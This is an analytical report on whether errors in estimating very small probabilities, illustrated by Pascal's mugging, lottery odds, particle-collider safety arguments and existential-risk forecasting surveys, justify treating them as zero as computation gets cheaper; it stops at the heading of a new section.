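# Whether estimation error justifies ignoring very small probabilities, however cheap computation becomes

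## Two reasons for ignoring a very small probability

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know how its choices will turn out. Its standard advice is to list the possible outcomes of each option, multiply each one's value by its probability, and take the option with the highest total. Few people object to this in insurance or medicine. The advice becomes hard to accept when an outcome is extremely unlikely but also extremely valuable. A large enough value outweighs any improbability, so an agent who follows the advice will accept a sure loss for the sake of an outcome that will almost certainly never happen.

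One reason for ignoring a very small probability is that remote possibilities aren't worth the effort of thinking about them. Another is that nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to act on them. The first reason gets weaker as computation gets cheaper, but the second might not. This report is about whether the second reason is sound.

### Pascal's mugging

The standard test case is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue, with vastly smaller numbers, in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger has forgotten his gun, so he tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet. He offers to come back the next day with double the money, then ten times as much. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man will keep a promise. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the money, and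 Pascal replies that this promise is much less credible because the man probably doesn't have that much.

The mugger then changes his offer. He claims to have magical powers that let him grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal thinks the probability that the mugger has these powers is one in a quadrillion, and the probability that he has them and will use them to keep his word is one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Pascal values every extra happy day equally and his wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would be an even trade. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸. Pascal can find no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

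The arithmetic is a calculation of expected value: the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Paying the mugger has two outcomes that matter, the prize and nothing at all. The prize contributes

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days,

and the other outcome contributes zero. Against a wallet worth one day, that leaves a surplus of 99. Nothing in the sum is infinite. The older argument known as Pascal's wager, in which belief in God earns an infinite reward, invites the reply that infinite values break the mathematics. That reply does not help against the mugger.

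Pascal's figure of 10⁻¹⁶ is a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, rather than something he measured. A chance is a probability fixed by a physical process, such as the spin of a roulette wheel. The encyclopedia article *Probability and Chance* illustrates the difference with a hurricane forecast. If the meteorologists have made a mistake, they and their audience may be confident that a hurricane is coming when the chance of one is very low. In the alley, there is no such physical process. The mugger either has the powers or lacks them, and 10⁻¹⁶ describes only how strongly Pascal believes him.

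Pascal could keep his wallet by discounting to zero, which means treating a small probability as zero when making a decision while still believing the event is possible. The offer would then be worthless, because zero times 10¹⁸ is zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed discounting to zero in 1714, and some philosophers defend it today. But Pascal believes the probability is above zero, so he needs a reason to act as though it were zero.

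### The effort-based ground

Thinking takes time, attention and money. The effort-based ground is the argument that an agent may ignore a remote possibility because thinking about it costs more than it is worth. Let p be the agent's first, rough credence in the possibility. Let G be how much better off the agent would be for having considered it, if the possibility turns out to be real. Let c be the cost of the thinking. The agent should then consider the possibility only if

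p × G > c,

which is the same as saying that p must exceed a threshold of c/G.

*Ignoring Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2001) uses this reasoning to explain why people don't insure against rare, ruinous losses even when the terms are good. The consumer in the model knows how large the loss would be but has to pay a fixed search cost to learn its probability and the price of cover. When the search cost is high, the best strategy can be to ignore insurance altogether. The published version, *Neglecting Disaster* (2004), describes the cost of discovering a rare event's true probability as a threshold that can keep people from buying insurance.

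Suppose that investigating a possible disaster would save a household $100,000 if the disaster happened. If an adequate investigation costs $100, the threshold is 1 in 1,000, and the household can reasonably ignore any such disaster it believes is less likely than that. The threshold falls to 1 in 100,000 if investigating costs $1, 1 in 10 million if it costs one cent, and 1 in 10 billion if it costs a thousandth of a cent. Because the threshold is proportional to c, the cost of investigating, it stays above zero as long as investigating costs something, but it can get as close to zero as we like if the cost keeps falling.

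How fast c falls depends on the quality of thinking the agent buys. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, compared the past prices of AI language models with their scores on tests of science knowledge, mathematics and programming. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied a marketplace for such models between 2024 and 2026 and found a slower fall of about 70 percent a year, after adjusting for quality. The price of the household's investigation would fall from $100 to one cent in four years at a tenfold annual fall, and in between seven and eight years at 70 percent. Both rates apply to thinking of a fixed quality. For an agent that always insists on the best model available, c rises instead, because Gundlach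 and colleagues also found that the price of running the most advanced models was increasing by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

Researchers in artificial intelligence have a more general form of the rule, which dates from 1991. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that each possible computation may change an agent's beliefs, and with them the action that looks best. The value of the computation is the expected gain in utility from this change, minus the cost of the computation. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. This form makes explicit a point that is only implicit in the simple formula. If considering a possibility could not change what the agent does, then G is zero and any computation spent on it is wasted.

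Whether an agent can ignore a small probability also depends on how it groups possibilities. Kunreuther and Pauly recommend bundling rare perils, such as floods and earthquakes, into a single policy, partly because their combined probability may be large enough to deserve attention when none of them deserves it alone. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a household can ignore a peril with a probability of 1 in 10,000. But twenty such perils have a combined probability of about 1 in 500, so the household should investigate them if it can do so together for the same $100. An agent that finds a way to consider many possibilities at once can therefore lose this reason for ignoring them, even if the cost of an investigation stays the same.

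The effort-based reason also does not require a cut-off, because agents can save effort on rare events without treating their probability as zero. *Lack of Preparation for Rare Events* models agents who can process only a finite amount of information and must divide it among the situations they may face. They divide it so that the expected loss from acting badly in a situation, multiplied by that situation's probability, is the same for every situation. If one crisis is a thousand times rarer than another, they prepare for it so much less that the expected loss when it comes is a thousand times larger.

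The effort of considering the mugger's offer does not justify Pascal in ignoring it. If thinking it over takes an evening, or a tenth of a day, and the prize is 10¹⁸ days, the effort would justify ignoring the offer only if his credence were below 10⁻¹⁹. His credence is a thousand times higher than that, and the mugger can lower the threshold further by promising more.

### The error-based ground

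Pascal's better argument for ignoring the mugger's offer is that he has estimated its probability too badly to act on it. This is the error-based ground. He arrived at 10⁻¹⁶ in a few seconds of conversation, by starting from one in a quadrillion and lowering it, and he has no records of earlier interdimensional visitors to check it against. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises philanthropists, gives a version of this argument. On this view, evidence has a limited resolution, meaning that two probabilities can be too close together for the evidence to distinguish them. Evidence usually cannot fix a definite probability for a very improbable outcome, so an agent sometimes has good reason to round such probabilities down to zero.

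The cost of thinking, c, does not appear in this argument, and so the argument seems safe from cheap computation. It does need three premises:

1. The error in a very small credence is as large as the credence itself, or larger.
2. More computation does not remove that error.
3. An error of that kind permits the agent to ignore the possibility.

Premise 1 concerns relative error, the size of an error divided by the quantity estimated. Pascal's absolute error is tiny, since he is surely right to within one in a trillion, and it matters only because he multiplies it by 10¹⁸. In a sequel to the dialogue in the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend, Arnauld, points out how small a change in Pascal's credence would reverse the verdict. If his credence is 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is worth 100 days. If it is 10⁻¹⁹, the offer is worth a tenth of a day, and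 he should keep his wallet. He probably could not tell these two credences apart by introspection. In another sequel, in Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), Pascal gives a range instead of a number, from 10⁻¹⁶ down to almost nothing. He should pay at some values in that range but not at others.

Ordinary people have trouble with much larger probabilities than these. Kunreuther and Pauly describe an experiment in which participants judged a fictitious chemical plant about equally safe whether its fatal risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. This supports premise 1 less than it may seem to, because the experimenters supplied the probabilities. The result shows that people react in much the same way to very different small probabilities, but not how far off they would be in estimating such probabilities themselves.

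Whether premise 2 holds depends on where the error comes from. Pascal may have reasoned badly from things he already knows, such as facts about confidence tricksters or the laws of nature. He could correct that with more time or a better mind. He may also lack evidence that would settle the matter, which thinking harder will not supply. Only error that would remain after unlimited thought supports the error-based ground.

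Premise 3 states that if an estimate of a very small probability is unreliable, we may ignore that probability, which is not obvious. Someone who doubts a figure of 10⁻¹⁶ has reason to think that the right figure may be lower, but it may also be higher. The doubt is not a reason to choose zero in particular.

Any one of the premises can be false while the other two are true. If premise 1 is false, the estimate is good and the agent can use it. If premise 2 is false, cheap computation undermines the error-based reason too, but later than the effort-based one. If premise 3 is false, the agent still has to make a decision despite a large error it cannot remove. The following sections discuss the premises in this order.

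### A lottery ticket and a mugger's word

Many very small probabilities can be estimated accurately. To win the jackpot in Powerball, an American lottery, a player must match five numbers between 1 and 69 and one more between 1 and 26, according to a guide by NBC Los Angeles. There are 11,238,513 ways to choose five numbers from 69, and multiplying by 26 gives 292,201,338 possible tickets. The North Dakota Lottery therefore lists the odds of the jackpot as 1 in 292,201,338. This figure is calculated from the rules of the game, though it could be slightly off if some of the balls were heavier than others.

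A player can use odds like these to estimate what a ticket is worth. When the jackpot was $1.2 billion, a winner could take nearly $600 million as a lump sum. Dividing that sum by the number of possible tickets shows that it adds roughly two dollars to a ticket's expected value, about the price of a ticket. Taxes and the risk of sharing the jackpot lower the value. The player may still decide not to buy a ticket, but can't give unknown odds as the reason.

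A very small probability can still be known precisely. If someone buys one ticket for each of two separate lottery draws, the probability that both win the jackpot is the square of 1 in 292 million, or about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷. That is less than an eighth of the 10⁻¹⁶ credence Pascal gives the mugger, yet anyone with a calculator can work it out to as many digits as they like. The lottery and the mugger therefore differ in more than the size of their probabilities. Pascal's figure is uncertain because it isn't based on a rule of counting or a record of past cases.

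Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* draws a similar contrast without a lottery. A warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In exchange for some pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. A shifty stranger asks for the same pocket change and promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, and would accept the warlord's but refuse the stranger's. The proposed explanation is that snow in Los Angeles, though very rare, fits the account of the world that a sensible person already believes, whereas the magic fits only accounts that such a person scarcely believes.

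Kaczmarek's test is whether a possibility is outlandish, which is different from whether its probability is hard to estimate. In this pair of cases, the outlandish possibility is also the one whose probability is harder to estimate. Weather records and forecasts limit how wrong an estimate of the chance of snow can be, but nothing comparable limits a guess about magic.

Estimation error can therefore justify ignoring the chance that the mugger is honest, but not the chance that the lottery ticket wins, and probably not the chance of snow. Anyone who wants to treat every probability below a fixed threshold as zero, including well-estimated ones, needs another argument.

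### Prior, posterior and log odds

Judging the size of an error in a credence requires two terms from Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. A prior is an agent's probability before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) uses the example of a doctor who forms a belief about a disease after observing a patient's symptoms. Suppose that 1 patient in 1,000 has the disease, so the doctor's prior is 0.001, and that a certain rash appears in 90 percent of patients with the disease and 1 percent of patients without the disease. Among 100,000 patients, 90 have both the disease and the rash, and 999 have only the rash. The doctor's posterior for a patient with the rash is therefore 90/(90 + 999), or about 8 percent.

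Pascal does the same thing less formally. He starts with some prior probability of meeting a magician in an alley, and the mugger offers his pale face, dark eyes and black clothes as evidence. In Russell's sequel, Pascal expects that his posterior for the next mugger could be 10⁻¹² or 10⁻²⁰, depending on how the man looks.

Numbers like these are easier to compare as log odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 10, a probability of one half has log odds of 0, and a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ has log odds of almost exactly −16. When p is small, one unit is about one order of magnitude. Updating on evidence means adding to the log odds or subtracting from them. The doctor's prior of 0.001 is −3.0 in log odds. The rash is 90 times as common among the sick as among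 the healthy, so it adds the logarithm of 90, or about 1.95. The posterior is then about −1.05, which is the same 8 percent as before.

The log-odds scale also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, which relative error does not. If the evidence supports 10⁻¹⁶, Pascal's relative error is 9 if he says 10⁻¹⁵ but only 0.9 if he says 10⁻¹⁷. Both estimates are off by a factor of ten, which is one unit in log odds. Premise 1 sets a fairly low bar on this scale. An estimate that is double or half of what the evidence supports already has an error about as large as the credence, but it is off by only 0.3 units. The mistake that would turn Pascal's bargain into a bad deal in Arnauld's example, from −16 to −19, is ten times as large.

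## Finding out how large the error is

Whether an estimate is off by a factor of two, the threshold in premise 1, depends mostly on its source. The simplest source is a count of past cases, and we can calculate its typical error with arithmetic alone.

### Counting cases

Suppose an engineer wants to know how often a valve sticks. She operates it n times, and each time it sticks with probability p, regardless of what happened before. On average she will see np cases. When p is small, the actual count typically differs from that average by about √(np), so the relative error of her estimate is about

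√(np) / np = 1/√(np).

The relative error therefore depends only on how many cases she can expect to see. Her estimate will typically be off by 10 percent with 100 expected cases, by 50 percent with four, and by 100 percent with one, where premise 1 holds. To get a typical error of 10 percent she needs n = 100/p trials, which is 10,000 if p is 1 in 100 and 10¹¹ if p is 1 in a billion. At one trial a second, 10¹¹ trials take about 3,200 years.

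Most people who estimate a very small probability p have never seen a case, but they can still put an upper bound on p. The chance of seeing no case in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small and drops to 5 percent when np reaches 3. If p were above about 3/n, a case would have turned up at least 95 percent of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound. After 1,000 trials without a case, the bound is 0.3 percent. Lowering it to one in a billion takes 3 billion trials without a case. The data give no lower bound, because 1,000 trials without a case are almost exactly as likely if p is 10⁻¹⁶ as if it is one in a million.

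Peters, Adamou and colleagues (2020) show in *What are we weighting for?* how rarity affects absolute and relative error. In their example, an event happens in 0.1 percent of cases in the long run, and someone makes 100 observations. About 99.5 percent of such series contain the event once or not at all, so the observer will conclude either that it never happens or that it is ten times as common as it really is. If the event happens half the time instead, about 99.5 percent of series contain it between 35 and 65 times. Within these ranges, the estimate for the common event can be off by 15 percentage points, which is less than a third of its true frequency. The estimate for the rare event is off by at most 0.9 points, but that is nine times its true frequency. In general, making an event 100 times rarer cuts the absolute error by a factor of ten, so the relative error grows tenfold.

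Peters and colleagues use this to reinterpret a well-known result from psychology. In experiments with gambles, people tend to act as though rare events were more likely than the experimenter has told them, and psychologists usually treat this as a mistake. Peters and colleagues point out that the experimenter knows the probabilities, whereas a person outside the laboratory has to estimate them from a limited record. They model someone who dislikes surprises and therefore adds one standard error to every estimate, then scales all the estimates down so that they sum to one. Before the scaling, the estimate for an event seen four times rises by half, and the estimate for an event seen 2,500 times rises by 2 percent. The scaling therefore leaves rare events with a larger share of the total probability and common events with a smaller one. They conclude that caution may favour raising small probabilities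 rather than discounting them to zero.

The conclusion is weak as advice for Pascal. The plain count is already correct on average over many series, so the reason to raise it is a dislike of surprises, not accuracy. Someone who fears a flood has a reason to overestimate its chance, but caution is hardly a reason for Pascal to overestimate his chance of winning a prize. Adding the standard error also changes nothing when an event has no recorded cases, because Peters and colleagues compute the standard error of a zero count as zero. The 3/n bound is the better guide in that case.

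In practice, engineers arrive at a probability of one in a billion by multiplying larger probabilities, not by running 100 billion trials. If a plant has three safety devices and each fails once in 1,000 uses, all three fail together once in a billion uses, provided the failures are independent. Measuring each failure rate to within 10 percent takes 100,000 trials, or 300,000 for the three, and the product is then accurate to within about 17 percent. Multiplying takes fewer trials only because it assumes independence. If a flood disables all three devices once in a million uses, the true probability is about a thousand times higher than the calculated one, and testing the devices separately would never reveal the error.

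### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for mistakes of this kind. Let X be the event that a catastrophe happens, and let A be the proposition that the argument behind a probability estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A),

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A, and ¬A means that the argument is unsound. A scientist who calculates the risk of a catastrophe supplies only P(X|A). The reader has to supply the rest.

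Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that a catastrophe would be very unlikely even if the argument were flawed, and puts that at 1 in 1,000 as well. The formula gives

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. In log odds that is a move from −9 to −6, as large as the one in Arnauld's example, but upwards. Almost all of the new total comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the catastrophe did happen, a bad argument would be a far better explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. A reported probability of 10 percent would barely move under the same correction, and so the problem mainly concerns small probabilities.

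Ord and colleagues argue that when P(X|A) is extremely low, doubt about the argument raises the probability, because practically any value of P(X|¬A) will be higher. They accept that for estimates in general, doubt could just as well lower it. They also apply the formula to their own reasoning. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that their reasoning is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the probability comes out at about one in 10 million, a hundred times that figure.

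The corrected figure is still only as accurate as the guess about P(X|¬A). The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ if a catastrophe has a 1 in 100,000 chance when the argument is flawed, and about 10⁻⁴ if it has a 1 in 10 chance. Ord and colleagues concede that people usually have very little idea what value of P(X|¬A) to use. Their formula shows that one in a billion was too precise, but it leaves a range of four orders of magnitude.

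### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues begin their estimate of P(¬A) with the retraction rate. In a 2007 analysis, Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal came under as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so Ord and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound.

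They then divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, such as Newton's, and builds a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the relevant bodies. The calculations turn that model into a probability. The theory and the model don't have to be exactly true, only adequate, meaning that they predict the relevant features with the precision the question needs. The argument is sound if the theory is adequate (T), the model is adequate (M) and the calculations are correct (C). If mistakes in calculation are independent of the other two, then

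P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

Ord and colleagues give error rates only for calculations. In several hospital studies, 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involved a wrong dose, even though staff have every reason to get the numbers right. In sampled papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained a mistake, usually in rounding or copying. Audits of working spreadsheets found errors in around 88 percent of them. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to check it, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better. They suggest an error rate of 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation.

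For models and theories, Ord and colleagues give historical cases instead of error rates. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They were wrong by a factor of two to four. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats the planet, and was wrong by a factor of more than 100. Ord and colleagues call Kelvin's error a failure of theory, since no amount of care with the model would have revealed it.

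All of these rates date from 2008 or earlier, and none comes from risk analysis. They also count different things. A rounding mistake in a journal article rarely overturns its conclusion, so 11 percent is much too high as an estimate of P(¬A), while the retraction rate is probably too low. The evidence supports a chance of roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 that a careful scientific argument contains a serious flaw. Even this rough estimate is enough to make a bare figure of one in a billion suspect.

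### The collider cases

Ord and colleagues' main example is the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. One worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, was that it could create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars, which amounts to a very large number of trials without a disaster. In 1999 Dar, De Rujula and colleagues used this record to calculate a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year of operation.

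Their argument has around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent. The possibility of error would then add more to the total risk than the calculated risk does, unless the chance of disaster given an error is below about 1 in 1.5 million.

The cosmic-ray argument had a gap. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The Earth's survival therefore can't be treated as a series of ordinary trials, because nobody would have been around to record a failure. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators at less than 10⁻¹² per year, which is lower than the earlier bound. The argument was flawed but its reassuring conclusion held, which is some reason to think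 that P(X|¬A) is small in cases like this one.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that would swallow the planet. Ord and colleagues asked how reliable the safety case had to be. The disaster would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then the probability that the safety argument is flawed and the disaster happens, P(X|¬A) P(¬A), has to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality contains a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error must be below 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues saw no substantial argument for a figure that low. They stress that the numbers are illustrative, and they concluded that the safety case needed more work, not that the collider was dangerous. The years of safe operation since then are weak evidence either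 way, because they would also be likely if the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000.

They did praise the safety analysis by Giddings and Mangano (2008), which makes three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. First, several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. Second, if it did not evaporate, it would probably be unable to shed its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced harmful black holes. Third, if it were both stable and neutral, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or black holes like it would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

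A second argument can help a great deal. Suppose another team reaches the safety report's figure by a separate argument, which also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is still 1 in 1,000, the total probability of catastrophe drops from about one in a million to about two in a billion. But real arguments often share a theory, a data set or a habit of thought. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw common to both, the total rises to about one in 10 million.

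### How many claims fallibility can raise

Human reasoning fails far more often than once in a million times, but refusing to assign any probability below one in a million for that reason would help the mugger. At one in a million, his offer of 10¹⁸ days has an expected value of a trillion days to Pascal.

The rule cannot be right, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities cannot add up to more than 1. If each of n such possibilities has a probability of at least f, then

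n × f ≤ 1.

The probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses can't add up to more than one, so a floor of one in a million can cover at most a million of them. If each of the roughly 292 million possible Powerball tickets had at least a one in a million probability of winning the jackpot, their probabilities would add up to at least 292. The highest floor that all the tickets can share is about one in 292 million, which is already each ticket's probability.

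The lottery also shows why Ord and colleagues' formula does not lead to the general rule. A player's calculation of the odds may be flawed because someone might have rigged the draw, but the player has no reason to think a rigged draw would favour this ticket. P(X|¬A) is therefore still about 1 in 292 million, and so is the total probability. Doubt about an argument raises a small probability only if the possible flaws would make that outcome more likely.

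*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013) makes the point in another dialogue with the mugger, who now promises to save a number of lives far too large to write out. The mugger asks whether an error-prone brain could make that many statements and be wrong about only one or so of them. Yudkowsky's character admits that it could not, but still refuses to pay. He says that a general tendency to make mistakes cannot raise the probability of arbitrary statements, because his prior would then sum to more than 1. A hypothesis must therefore meet some condition, he argues, before anyone needs to worry about being overconfident in rejecting it.

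Yudkowsky does not state the condition exactly, but his character changes his mind when the mugger tears a hole in the sky. Seeing evidence he had thought practically impossible makes him doubt his original probability, so he no longer trusts an ordinary update from it. Merely imagining such evidence does not have this effect. Ord and colleagues suggest a similar condition when they consider whether their argument would forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping it will destroy the world, but there is no plausible mechanism, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous and the two possibilities cancel out. With the colliders, physicists could describe a mechanism and say which button would set it off.

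The limit also applies to more plausible claims than the mugger's. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a blog post, discusses the argument that even a 1 percent credence in a model with extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, however credible the rival models are. At most 100 mutually exclusive models can each have a credence of at least 1 percent. A few serious models could each receive that much, but anyone who assigns 1 percent to a particular model needs a reason that would not apply equally well to a thousand others.

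Pascal has little reason to set a floor on the probability that the mugger will keep his promise. Another stranger could say that the reward will come only if Pascal throws his wallet in the river, and a third that it will come only if he keeps the wallet. Pascal's general fallibility gives him no more reason to believe one of them than another. He may still think that 10⁻¹⁶ is too low for this mugger, but he needs evidence about the man to justify that.

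### How well people estimate small probabilities

Many small probabilities are guessed rather than counted or calculated, so their error depends on how well people guess. Research on this began with causes of death, where guesses can be checked against official statistics. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people, including college students and members of the League of Women Voters, how often Americans died from each of 41 causes. Participants overestimated the small frequencies and underestimated the larger ones. They also exaggerated the frequency of some causes relative to others that were equally common.

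Since then, a programme led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock has identified superforecasters, people with exceptional records on questions about world events, in tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that over four years and more than 400 questions, the programme's error scores were 25 to 70 percent lower than those of its competitors. But the organisers deliberately chose questions whose answers experts thought had a probability between 10 and 90 percent. Nobody had tested whether the same methods of selection and training work for very rare events. Tetlock and colleagues say there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of these methods to fall towards zero as events get rarer, although neither they nor their critics know how quickly.

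The usual scoring method, the Brier score, would not have detected the difference anyway. It squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance and a forecaster says one in a million, the forecast is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but the expected score gets worse by only about one millionth. For rare events, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, under which forecasters receive a very heavy penalty, but only when something happens that they had given almost no chance.

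In 2022 Tetlock and others ran a tournament on threats to human survival. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters explained their forecasts to one another for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. On average the specialists put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the superforecasters at 1 percent. For extinction caused by artificial intelligence, the median was 3 percent among specialists and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

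Disagreement of this kind sets a minimum for the error even when nobody knows the right answer. If two estimates differ by a factor of R, at least one is off by a factor of √R or more, assuming that the shared evidence supports only one answer. For the specialists and superforecasters on total extinction, R is 6, so at least one group is off by a factor of about 2.4, just above the threshold for premise 1. Individuals disagreed far more: excluding answers of zero, the superforecasters' estimates of extinction from artificial intelligence spread over about eleven orders of magnitude, so at least one must have been off by a factor of more than 300,000.

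A group's estimates can change greatly when the same question is asked differently. Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, describes an example in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The researchers surveyed several hundred members of the public online. When asked for percentages, respondents gave a median probability of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by artificial intelligence. The researchers then showed the same people a list of reference probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by artificial intelligence.

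The two median answers for total extinction differ by a factor of 750,000, or nearly six units of log odds. By the same reasoning as before, at least one of the medians is off by a factor of more than 800, whatever the true probability is. This is much better evidence for premise 1 than the chemical plant experiment, because here the participants had to produce the numbers themselves.

The experiment does not show which answer is better. The researchers changed the format of the question and added the examples at the same time, so the effect could come from either. In a follow-up Karger describes, they removed the lowest reference probabilities from the list, and several participants chose the lowest number that remained. Those people may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, with no particular number in mind. As of the interview, the researchers had not tried the same treatment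 on superforecasters or specialists, so how far it would move their answers is unknown.

Reference probabilities can sometimes help. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed lower than one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. The correct answer is around 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20 and her second by a factor of 1.4. This is only one person answering one question, but it shows that a single relevant fact can shrink an error of more than an order of magnitude to a small one. Karger said that early results from a larger experiment also suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts of rare events than others.

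### Language models and the limits of testing

Language models have learned much of how they handle probability from human writing. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares how models and people interpret verbal expressions of probability. The models largely rank the expressions in the same order as people do, but they do not match people's calibration, which is how accurate the numbers behind the words are. Consistency and accuracy were also only loosely related in the experiments. A model that gives the same probability every time may still be inaccurate, so repeating the question a thousand times is a poor way to measure the error. Assigning a credence of one in a billion is a harder test than interpreting the everyday words in the study.

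For a single forecaster, human or machine, that harder test is practically impossible to run directly. A forecaster is well calibrated at 10 percent if about a tenth of the events they rate at 10 percent happen. Checking this takes a few hundred forecasts. At one in a billion, measuring the frequency to within 10 percent takes 10¹¹ forecasts of independent events. Even showing that the frequency is no higher than one in a billion takes 3 billion forecasts, with none of the events happening. If all 400 or so questions in the intelligence tournaments had concerned such events and none had happened, the 3/n bound would still have been 0.75 percent. A language model could produce 3 billion forecasts quickly, but people would still have to find 3 billion independent events and learn how each turned out.

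The error is even harder to measure for forecasts of human extinction, because the world has only one history and no forecaster could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that most forecasts of existential risk for 2030 were very low. If humanity survives until then, forecasters who said 1 in 1,000 will have done almost as well as those who said 1 in a billion.

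Researchers can still test estimates of small probabilities indirectly. They can ask people about rare causes of death with known rates, as Karger did, and see which methods produce the most accurate answers. When a scientific model of a catastrophe also predicts how often smaller disasters of the same kind will happen, Ord and colleagues suggest comparing those predictions with the historical record. Both checks require extrapolation. A person who is good at estimating deaths from bee stings may be bad at estimating the chance of extinction, and small disasters may have different causes from large ones.

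### Where premise 1 holds

Premise 1 is false for a lottery ticket and for any rare event with enough recorded cases. If 100 people in a country of 50 million die of something in a typical year, each person's annual risk is 1 in 500,000, and we can estimate it to within about 10 percent from a single year's count. An agent therefore cannot dismiss that risk as too small to estimate.

For a probability that comes from a scientific argument, premise 1 holds once the calculated figure is lower than P(X|¬A) P(¬A), which is about one in a million with Ord and colleagues' illustrative numbers. Below that threshold, the figure is too low by a factor of two or more, and the size of the correction is uncertain. Independent arguments lower the threshold, so an estimate of one in a billion can be reasonably good if several separate lines of evidence support it.

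Premise 1 is best supported when people judge events that have no record and no tested model. In the extinction survey, changing the question changed the answer by far more than a factor of two, and specialists who had argued for months still disagreed by more than the premise requires. Pascal is in a weaker position than any of these people when he guesses at a stranger's magical powers, so premise 1 is very probably true of his estimate.

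## Sorting the error by what would reduce it

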